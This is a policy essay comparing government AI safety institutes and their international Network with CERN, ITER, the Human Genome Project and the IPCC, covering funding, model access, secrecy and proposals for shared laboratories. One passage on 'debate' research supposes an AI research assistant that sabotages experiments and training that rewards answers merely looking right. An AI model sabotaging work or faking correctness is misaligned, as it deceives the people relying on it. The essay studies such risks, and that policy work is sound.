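# Lessons from CERN, ITER, the Human Genome Project and the IPCC for joint work by government AI safety institutes

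## What AI safety institutes do, and the four projects they are compared with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The first opened in the United Kingdom in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Private companies build and own nearly all of these models, so an institute usually has to ask the company for access. Ideally it can examine a model before the public can use it, which is called pre-release access.

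Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, cooperate on this work through a voluntary network. People disagree about whether that is enough, and those who want a firmer arrangement tend to cite precedents from international science: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France; the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports on the state of climate research. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies and thirty-five existing organisations that people commonly offer as examples.

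### Five institutes

The British AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for research grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises another £120 million, which one cannot add to the annual figure without knowing how many years it covers. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. Both the testing and the access depend on the developers' goodwill. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and in autumn 2026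 a White House request to developers interrupted its access for 17 days.

The smaller American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the center's record, and so most writing about it, is under the name CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center's task since June 2025 has been to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

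Estimates of CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million to roughly $15 million, depending on what they include. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11.0 million and report a request for $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, which Congress was still considering in June 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates roughly $15 million for fiscal year 2026 by including that year's part of a $10 million government loan. By any of these estimates, the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, spends far less on its institute than Britain does.

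CAISI's standing inside its own government is also unsettled. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November, ABC News reported, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that a White House office now expected informal reports from CAISI's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three of CAISI's senior people to the White House. Later in November, CAISI still asked for public comment on draft guidance, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces; "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. CAISI is thus still writing about how to test while withholding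 its own test results, which is awkward for foreign partners because they can adopt an American method but cannot check it against American results.

Japan and Singapore have more modest institutes, and neither can compel a company to do anything. Japan launched its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. A committee drawn from many ministries steers the institute, which writes guides on how to evaluate AI systems. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology in general. Since that sum is not a budget for testing frontier models, it makes a poor comparison with the British institute's budget.

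The EU's member of the group, the European AI Office, is a different sort of body. It is part of the European Commission, has well over a hundred staff, and enforces a law. Under the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, the Commission can demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which these developers can be fined. A company that shares a model with the UK institute does so voluntarily and may hope for useful advice in return, whereas a company dealing with the AI Office is dealing with its regulator. If the two offices want to share findings, the company therefore has reason to care which office is receiving them. This difficulty arises from the AI Office's legal powers, even without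 any rivalry between governments.

### Evaluation and alignment research

The institutes' technical work consists of evaluations and alignment research. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend.

A recent evaluation by the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long a dangerous skill will stay under a company's control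 before it is available to everyone. But the measurement becomes outdated with the next release, and another institute could reproduce it only by running the same tasks at the same settings.

One example of alignment research is the work on "debate". A person may be unable to judge the work of a more capable AI system, so training on human approval could reward answers that merely look right. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and try to expose flaws in each other's arguments, while a human judges the exchange. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so that training on this game produces an honest system. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK institute worked out what one would have to show before relying on debate, using the case of an AI research assistant that might sabotage a company's experiments. The four claims to establish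 are that the assistant has become good at the game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the honesty lasts once the assistant is in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The second claim is the hard one, and testing one more model cannot settle it.

The UK institute also pays outsiders to work on such questions. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in technical AI safety (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

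These two kinds of work need different things from a partnership, so an arrangement that suits one may do little for the other. Evaluators need access to a particular model, often in the few weeks before its release, and they need to agree on test settings closely enough for scores from Tokyo and London to be comparable. Alignment researchers can often work over years, starting from published ideas and smaller models. They lack people and computing time, and sometimes access to a model's inner workings, which companies restrict more tightly than ordinary use of the model.

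### The Network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed on the idea of linking their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST says CAISI founded the network under its earlier name. China is not a member, although Chinese companies made both of the open models in the British cyber test.

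In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, to keep up with the pace of the technology, and names the UK as the Network's coordinator. By then both the British and the American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The members describe their common purpose somewhat differently. British ministers talk about trust and the AI adoption they expect to follow from it, while NIST wants practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

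The Network's main products so far are documents about method. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which its members agree, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, report their methods fully enough that others can repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty, and check how a model behaves in more than one language. Evaluators are unlikely to object to any of this, and the open questions are more informative. Members had not settled how far to publish methods that might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, how flexible a common report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model.

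Some members then took one open question each. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that by the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Singaporean institute had written about testing whole systems, the Canadian institute about what evaluators should disclose, and the French institute about what to prioritise when money and time are short. That month the Network also completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two results comparable, and capability elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Several members have also run joint testing exercises, in which they run or score the same tests and compare methods. All of this work is on evaluation; the Network's new name does not mention alignment research, and none of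 the agreed points or open questions concerns it.

The Network's members adopted a non-binding mission statement at their first meeting, in San Francisco, but they have no treaty. They have no common budget either. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million at that meeting for research on AI-generated content, but these were separate pledges, and each donor decided where its money went. Staff of the national institutes do the Network's work, and the coordinator's officials are British civil servants. The Network has no right of its own to examine any model, so a member that loses access to one cannot regain it through the Network.

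### The four projects

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, operates particle accelerators on the border between France and Switzerland, near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, when none of them could match American physics on its own, and the organisation was established in 1954. It now has 25 member states, which contribute roughly in proportion to national income and supply most of its annual budget of well over a billion Swiss francs. Physicists there discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989. CERN is the standard example of a shared laboratory, a single institution with its own staff and equipment that several states fund together.

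ITER is an experimental fusion reactor designed to produce ten times as much power as goes into heating its fuel. Reagan and Gorbachev backed the idea at their 1985 meeting in Geneva. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in southern France in 2006. At the time, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, but the exact figure is unknown because the members contribute mostly in kind, supplying finished parts instead of money. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the total at $65 billion, which ITER's management disputed. Under the schedule management presented in 2024, research begins in 2034 and operation with the full fusion fuel in 2039.

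The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to sequence the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health started it, and twenty centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and China did the sequencing. It was a distributed consortium, in which separate national centres each did part of a common task under common rules. The United States spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices, slightly less than the original estimate. The centres announced a working draft in 2000 and declared the sequence finished in April 2003, two years early. The finished sequence covered about 92 percent of the genome, and a later group of researchers completed the rest in 2022.

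The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what published research shows about climate change. Unlike the other three projects, it does no experiments and builds no machines. It has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, so its central budget is under ten million Swiss francs in a typical year, far less than those of the other three. It completed its sixth full assessment in 2023, and negotiators drew on earlier ones for the UN climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Its motto, which *International AI Institutions* quotes, is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The IPCC is a useful model for how AI safety institutes could agree on what the evidence shows, but not for how they could produce it.

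### What a comparison can establish

Four questions bear on what the institutes could borrow from these projects. How did each project divide its work among states? What data and results did the partners share, and how soon? How did governments protect their national interests within a common effort? How did a public project keep pace with private competitors pursuing the same or a similar goal? The last question does not apply equally to all four, since the genome project had a commercial rival but CERN has never had one for its colliders.

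*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals to copy an older organisation may underestimate how much world politics has changed since that organisation began. States now more often expand an existing body than found a new one, and the United States has come to prefer non-binding agreements to treaties, which were the legal basis of both CERN and ITER. The same review cites Roberts's objection to an IPCC for AI, that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments and AI has had nothing comparable.

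That objection shows a good way to test an analogy, which is to identify something that helped the original project work and check whether the new case has it too. People who argue that AI needs a CERN because CERN succeeded skip that step. CERN's founders pooled their money because one accelerator cost more than any of them could pay. The British institute tests most of the leading models on less than a tenth of CERN's budget, and is limited by what it has permission to do. A shared laboratory would have to help with permission, and CERN's history is weak evidence that it could, since CERN's members own the machine they study with. The genome project could divide the DNA among different centres because the human genome would be the same in ten years' time and any centre could check another's sequence, whereas a frontier model may have a successor within months.

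An analogy between these projects and the safety institutes is stronger when the cause behind it does not depend on the field. Governments want a return on their money whether they are paying for magnets or software tests, and scientists who fear losing credit hold on to their data in any field. People mostly propose copying organisations that worked, so these four famous projects are a small sample that makes international science look more successful than it is. ITER helps correct for this because it has had delays and cost overruns despite a treaty, a shared site and seven willing members.

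## The case for one shared laboratory, as at CERN

A shared laboratory appeals most to people who think the safety institutes are too small for their task. Research on frontier models takes scarce chips, engineers whom companies pay very well, and access to the models, and each institute must get these on one government's budget. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, makes this part of the case, although he doubts anyone can copy CERN. He points out that even the United States struggled to pay for big physics alone. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, while CERN was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost.

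Pooling could also help with access. If ten institutes each want to examine a model before its release, the developer must negotiate with all ten, and the model might leak from any of them. One laboratory could negotiate once and keep the models on one guarded site. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, suggested in 2024 that such a laboratory could test and compare models from rival companies on a scale no company could manage alone. It added that CERN's treaty gives it legal immunities and direct government funding, which make it harder for politicians to pressure than a national laboratory. The American institute has since stopped publishing its research, which makes that protection look more valuable.

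Who owns the results also matters. Companies have little reason to pay for benchmarks and auditing tools that their competitors could use for free. A national institute might pay for them, but when it criticises a foreign company's model, people may suspect it of protecting its own country's industry. Frazier adds that foreign experts may hesitate to join a body with national aims, if the law lets them join at all. A finding that researchers from many countries publish together should be easier to believe.

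### Three plans with one name

"CERN for AI" can mean a safety research laboratory that would study companies' models, or a public developer that would train frontier models itself. In Brussels it often means something more modest, a shared computing facility for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields. The European Commission's science advisers proposed a plan of this kind in March 2024, and CEPS's *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists it as a "CERN for AI in Science".

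These plans can conflict. A safety laboratory depends on the goodwill of AI companies, which a public developer could lose by competing with them. A computing facility does not need the companies' cooperation, but it does not give researchers access to the internals of closed models.

The most ambitious proposal for a public AI developer comes from Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he wants companies and countries to gradually merge their frontier work into one civilian project. They would start with chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable thieves, then work together on safety and agree how much risk to accept. They would pool their computing power only after these steps, to train systems well beyond human intelligence and spread the benefits around the world.

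Brundage's main practical argument is that a project far ahead of everyone else could take the time to fix a safety problem, whereas companies in a close race cannot easily stop to do so. The project's lead would have to be large, so most of the leading developers would have to join. Brundage wants the United States to lead the project from the start and thinks nobody can postpone the question of China for long. He offers the plan as a scenario worth discussing and is not certain it is the right one.

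### The AI Safety Project

The idea of a shared safety laboratory goes back to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which eleven researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Brundage, wrote before the first safety institute opened. Others had already called for large public programmes on AI safety. The paper set out what an institution modelled on CERN and ITER would contain, and called it the AI Safety Project.

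The Project would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with their developers. It would recruit leading experts, including some who do not yet work on safety, to study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues argued that safety research is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whoever pays, so each government and company is tempted to let the others pay, and a joint fund is one way to address this. They expected the American and British governments to start the Project with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would broaden later so that other countries would trust and use the results. The Project would publish whatever mattered for safety, and members could jointly own or cheaply license anything of commercial value.

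Ho and colleagues distinguished the Safety Project from a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them. They were also lukewarm about the Safety Project, and left open whether it would be the best way to do the research. Governments have since set up AI safety institutes, so a Safety Project would now have to draw staff and money from them or duplicate some of their work.

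### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The most detailed plan for a public developer is European. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took up the promise in a 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, which estimated the cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published early the next year, set out a design for a laboratory that would both study and build "trustworthy general-purpose AI".

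The laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The EU, member governments and private partners would commit most of the money at the start, and the laboratory would later earn some by licensing its models and renting out spare computing time. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the total at a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The yearly amount is several times what CERN spends and more than a hundred times what the British institute receives.

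Most of this money would go on chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The EU already supports AI Factories, which are public computing centres for start-ups and researchers, but the spending cap for each would buy only about 5,000 of these chips. Even the full sum would leave Europe behind the largest companies. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, but argue that the richest developer need not win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had done well with comparatively little. That is a fair point about research, but it is less reassuring for a laboratory that must replace its chips about every four years.

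Little of the design comes from CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" of the models Europe already has. In their view, universities reward publications and keep disciplines apart, European companies avoid risky long-term work, and public research bodies are too bureaucratic. They reject CERN's legal form because a new treaty organisation takes years to set up. CERN's way of working would also fit badly, because its members commit to a few very large machines and do no secret work, whereas this laboratory would pursue many risky projects at once and keep some of them secret.

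Petropoulos and colleagues borrow instead from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. ARPA hires unusual people as programme directors and lets them choose whom to fund. In the European version, a candidate would spend three months refining and defending a plan with the help of an expert panel. Successful candidates would run their programmes for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed points. Many programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, which would also spread the money among more countries. In-house teams at a secure site would handle work with dangerous uses, such as cyber defence research that could help attackers.

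At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to foundational research. This research includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and comes closest to what the safety institutes call alignment research. If spending were the same each year, a quarter would be roughly €2.5 billion a year, more than thirty times the British institute's entire funding. Anyone who cares mainly about safety might therefore support the plan for this research, but would also have to accept a new frontier developer.

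A board of politicians, one from each member country, would appoint the executive director and decide strategy. Votes would depend partly on how much each country has invested, whereas at CERN every member has one vote. Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. A Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and a Scaling and Deployment Board would review plans to train larger models or release them. The director would make daily decisions, because Petropoulos and colleagues fear that governments with a say over individual programmes would favour their own industries.

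Membership would come in tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. This would leave out six of the ten members of the institutes' Network, including the United States.

Petropoulos and colleagues chose a Joint Undertaking as the laboratory's legal form. This is a type of EU partnership that can take public and private money and admit countries outside the Union. Their precedent is EuroHPC, which runs the EU's supercomputing programme and started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. They also treat EuroHPC as a warning, because in 2023 it missed its recruitment target and ended up with a staff of 36. A laboratory that hopes to hire people away from frontier developers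 would need to recruit more successfully.

### What the EU has funded

The EU has so far paid mostly for computing. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a handful of very large data centres, or "gigafactories", and described the partnership behind them as akin to a CERN for AI. Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's science advisers, told Research Professional News (*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025) that the plan was "a great initiative" and consistent with the advisers' call for a "distributed institute for AI". In November 2025 the Commission also started RAISE, a pilot virtual institute for AI in science, with €107 million, less than half a percent of what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for.

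People who wanted a real laboratory were unimpressed, and Science|Business published the complaint under the title *The European Commission is playing with words*. In February 2026 the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens called again for a single pan-European research centre with long-term public money. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) repeated their warning against diluting or repackaging the idea. The Centre for Future Generations has recommended cheaper measures as well. Its *AI preparedness* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 percent and proposes faster permits for data centres so that private investors will pay for more.

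The closest thing to a new laboratory is a plan by a group called the European Frontier AI initiative to create a non-profit one. Its early priorities, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, include agents, robotics-related "physical AI" and models that simulate the world. These are mainly ways of making AI more capable. The online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that only a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies could win political support. European spending and plans so far fit that prediction. Such a laboratory would do little for the safety institutes unless it set aside money for the kind of work they do.

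### Whether AI research has what CERN had

Frazier accepts most of the case for pooling but objects that AI research lacks the conditions that produced CERN, starting with the political moment. Governments were probably more willing to create international bodies after the Second World War than at any other time, and today the leading AI powers are rivals. Chatham House agrees that starting such a body is harder now. Brundage answers that cooperation can start with small commitments instead of a grand treaty. One company could commit 1 percent of its computing power, another could match it, the first could then go to 3 percent, and some promises could take effect only once enough others had signed. This lowers the risk of each step, but still requires someone willing to go first.

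CERN also began with a small group of neighbouring countries that shared values and history. Frazier thinks an AI laboratory would need many more countries, and the AI companies too. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead start with a small group of friendly states and expand later. That may be enough for a public developer, but it would work less well for a laboratory that has to examine American models, because the United States, which has most of the leading developers, would be outside the group.

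Frazier also notes that CERN's convention limits it to pure science and rules out military work, which spared its members disputes over revenue and weapons. AI has military and commercial value, and even a laboratory devoted to risk would have to decide whether to only test models or also develop remedies. The Project proposed by Ho and colleagues has a fairly clear purpose, but some of its research would still have military uses. Petropoulos and colleagues would put such work behind a security barrier. Brundage, who wants a civilian project, calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan and is unsure whether to allow defensive work.

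A shared laboratory also needs its members to pool their resources. Several of CERN's members closed their national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva. Frazier sees no sign of similar willingness in AI. South Korea wants to be among the top three AI powers, France is paying for national champions, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Friendly countries hold back as well. Frazier notes that American law keeps Japanese citizens out of sensitive research that the US government sponsors. The best reply from Petropoulos and colleagues is to spread much of the work among the members, so that governments get something at home for their money. This would probably make the laboratory easier to fund, but it would lose some of the concentration that was the reason for having one.

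Finally, CERN's members leave much of the control to scientists, and Frazier doubts that governments would do so with AI. Advocates of a shared laboratory mostly agree. Petropoulos and colleagues would put politicians on its main board because they expect politicians to interfere anyway and would rather they did it openly.

Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice, and prefers a panel that assesses published research. His argument is strong against a worldwide laboratory with CERN's independence. Much of it does not apply to a smaller and more political laboratory, but such a laboratory would also have a weaker claim to the access and neutrality that made the idea attractive.

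### Safety researchers and stolen models

Even a well-funded shared laboratory might do harm by hiring safety researchers away from the frontier developers. Ho and colleagues worry that these researchers will understand the newest systems less well, and that the developers will have fewer people in-house to notice problems. They suggest letting people hold posts in both places. Chatham House adds that outsiders learn of a company's discoveries late, and that some researchers will not want to work behind the frontier. Brundage, by contrast, points out that the best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one project, which may not even be the one with the most capable model. Who is right depends on the work, because someone who tests a company's training methods has to be near them, but someone trying to prove when "debate" between two AI systems rewards honesty can work anywhere.

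Security is a harder problem. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Someone with ordinary access could train an imitation on its answers. Companies have commercial reasons to fear all of this, and governments have to worry that a dangerous model will spread. Ho and colleagues propose restricting membership, dividing up information inside the laboratory and giving each researcher only the access their task requires. Many evaluations only require sending a model questions and reading its replies. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but can often use an older and less sensitive model. These measures would also let researchers do much of the work without moving to a shared site.

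Brundage would instead build the secure site before pooling anything valuable, and have professionals, such as those at the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, attack it regularly to find its weaknesses. He acknowledges that the more the laboratory relies on one country's intelligence service for security, the less the other members will believe that it belongs to all of them.

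## The case for a network of national institutes that divide the work

A network avoids much of the trouble of a secure shared site, because each institute keeps its own staff, computers and secrets. Its supporters would leave the institutes under their own governments, link them more closely, and let each concentrate on what it does best. This needs no treaty and can start with the existing Network, whose members took six months to go from the plan agreed in Seoul to a mission statement (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). ITER's members took 21 years to go from a summit meeting to a signed agreement, though agreeing to build a reactor is harder than agreeing to hold meetings.

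Secrecy is probably the strongest reason to keep the institutes national. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires knowing which steps are hard, and governments classify some of that knowledge. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that institutes might share methods for such tests only with existing intelligence-sharing partners. It also advises against giving the whole Network pre-release access to models. Companies would have to trust the security of every member, and some members have more power over the companies than others do. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) likewise recommends that the two institutes withhold some kinds of information from the Network and decide on others case by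 case.

Adan, Guest and Araujo think companies probably cooperate with the British and American governments largely because they are located in those countries and feel pressure from those governments. If so, a national institute can get access that an international body could not. But a government can also use that pressure to block access, as the White House did in autumn 2026 when its request interrupted the British institute's testing.

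### Specialised institutes

In 2024 most of the institutes had budgets of about $10 million a year, and the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An institute of that size cannot have experts on everything. Belfield (2024) suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that one institute could work on interpretability while another studied how much models improve people's biological skills. He thought this could be more efficient than every institute spending a little on every risk.

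Governments already divide some of this work without a plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes national evaluators as often specialising in risks that fit their country's priorities and security expertise. In 2024, Allen and Adamson of CSIS thought it was too early to assign specialisms, since most institutes were only months old and some did not exist yet. They preferred to let more mature institutes, such as the British, American and Singaporean ones, do more of the work while Kenya and Australia contributed in narrower ways. Their objection is weaker now that the institutes are older, but the American institute's troubles suggest that a mature institute won't necessarily stay that way.

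Language is the easiest specialism to justify. In a 2025 joint testing exercise on AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. An institute in London could hire translators, but it would know less about the frauds Kenyans face.

The same exercise also shows how a specialist can end up as a supplier. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the Network's three published joint exercises, based on the exercises' documents. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but the documents do not show it running a model, though it may have been able to. The paper therefore separates the authority to decide what to test from control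 of the computers, money and model access that a test needs. An institute with only the authority cannot repeat a test when its partners lose interest.

Some proposed remedies would create new institutions outside the Network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for an African institute with its own access to advanced computing, to serve as a hub for the continent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit, described plans for a Global South network on AI safety and evaluation, led by the Digital Futures Lab, to fill a gap left by the existing Network's focus on richer countries. These bodies could find local risks that the Network's current members miss, but they would need money, and the members have not pooled money even for themselves.

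Specialisation also makes institutes depend on one another. In *Safer together* (2024), The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, favoured specialisation but warned that a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could make a partner stop cooperating. If the other members had since relied on the American institute for cyber results, they would have lost them when it stopped publishing its research. A prudent division of work would keep at least two institutes able to test each of the most dangerous capabilities, although this would give up part of the saving from specialisation.

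### Repeated tests

Belfield's main argument for closer cooperation between national institutes is the burden on developers of dealing with each one separately, which also counts in favour of a shared laboratory. He writes that developers will not want to give each government access in a different way, answer the same questions repeatedly, or wait through many rounds of evaluations that produce the same evidence. Where access is voluntary, a developer tired of repeated requests can refuse them.

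CSIS makes a similar argument about trade. If ten jurisdictions each ask a company to prove that a product is safe by a different measure, the cost can keep the product out of some markets. Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer tests, paid for the CSIS report. The argument is still reasonable, but developers would like to avoid some repeated tests that the public might want. For example, if two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they may discover that one made a mistake.

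Shared software would remove some of the waste while keeping the second test. The British institute gives away its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, and Singapore has one called Project Moonshot. An institute with access to the model can use a partner's toolkit to run the same test itself, and the developer does not have to learn a new procedure.

### Proposals for a stronger Network

Most plans include a permanent secretariat, a small office that would organise meetings and keep projects going between them. The Future Society compared three versions. In one, members would take turns hosting it, as in the G7. This shares influence, but each new host can change the agenda and may lose track of earlier work. A permanent office in one country would be steadier, though other members might suspect the host of running the Network for itself. An office inside the OECD or the United Nations would have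 legal immunity and a way to share costs in proportion to national income, but it would probably be slower and focus less on frontier models.

Adan, Guest and Araujo wanted permanent posts for the most developed institutes and one to three posts that rotate among the others. They expected the permanent posts to go to Britain and the United States. CSIS also wanted members that contribute more to have more say, and expected the same two countries to lead. Belfield proposed a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, to check between meetings whether companies were keeping their safety promises.

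So far the Network has only its British coordinator, and UKTN (2025) reported that Britain would use the role to shape work on the scientific measurement of AI. In February the American institute said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (NIST, 2026). Any member would do the same, which is a good reason not to leave coordination to one member's civil servants indefinitely. A few rotating posts would probably address most of this concern at little cost.

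Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested paying for those posts with voluntary contributions at first and perhaps a formula based on national income later. The money could also help poorer members join working groups, in which a few institutes take on one project. The three also proposed dividing membership into core members with votes, associates with access to some resources, and observers who help with particular projects. China could then be an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could be observers, without seeing everything that the core members share.

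Staff exchanges are a more modest step. CSIS recommended them as an early step because they are relatively cheap, and the British and American institutes had already agreed in 2024 to explore them. Exchanges can pass on skills that are hard to put in a manual, such as how to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the evaluator set up the task badly.

Common reporting formats would let institutes use one another's work without exchanging people. CSIS wanted members to agree first on the scope of terms such as "red teaming" (deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave). With a shared format, every institute would then report the same kinds of facts about a test, so a reader in Tokyo could see whether a British result differs because the model changed or because the test did. The Network's July 2026 guidance is a first step towards this.

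The last step is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results without repeating the test. The Future Society argued in 2024 that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility with all the others, which would save governments and developers money. The idea has some support in China too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, would begin with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. The report does not speak for the Chinese government, but it is encouraging that a group led mostly from China and an organisation advising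 the Network want much the same things.

The report also suggests that recognition is some way off. It reviews public information on 24 countries and finds that more than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation protocols, while fewer than 30 percent had them for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Because the second figure combines three things, it does not show how many countries would accept a foreign test result.

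Recognition would also be harder for some members than for others. An institute that tests models voluntarily would have to do little more than believe a partner's result. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office may have to defend a decision against a company's lawyers, so it would need to know exactly how the foreign institute ran the test. Members could therefore begin most easily with tests that carry no legal consequences, although developers gain least from having those tests recognized.

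### The Paris Declaration

Some of these proposals gained political support on 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers. They agreed a text that the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

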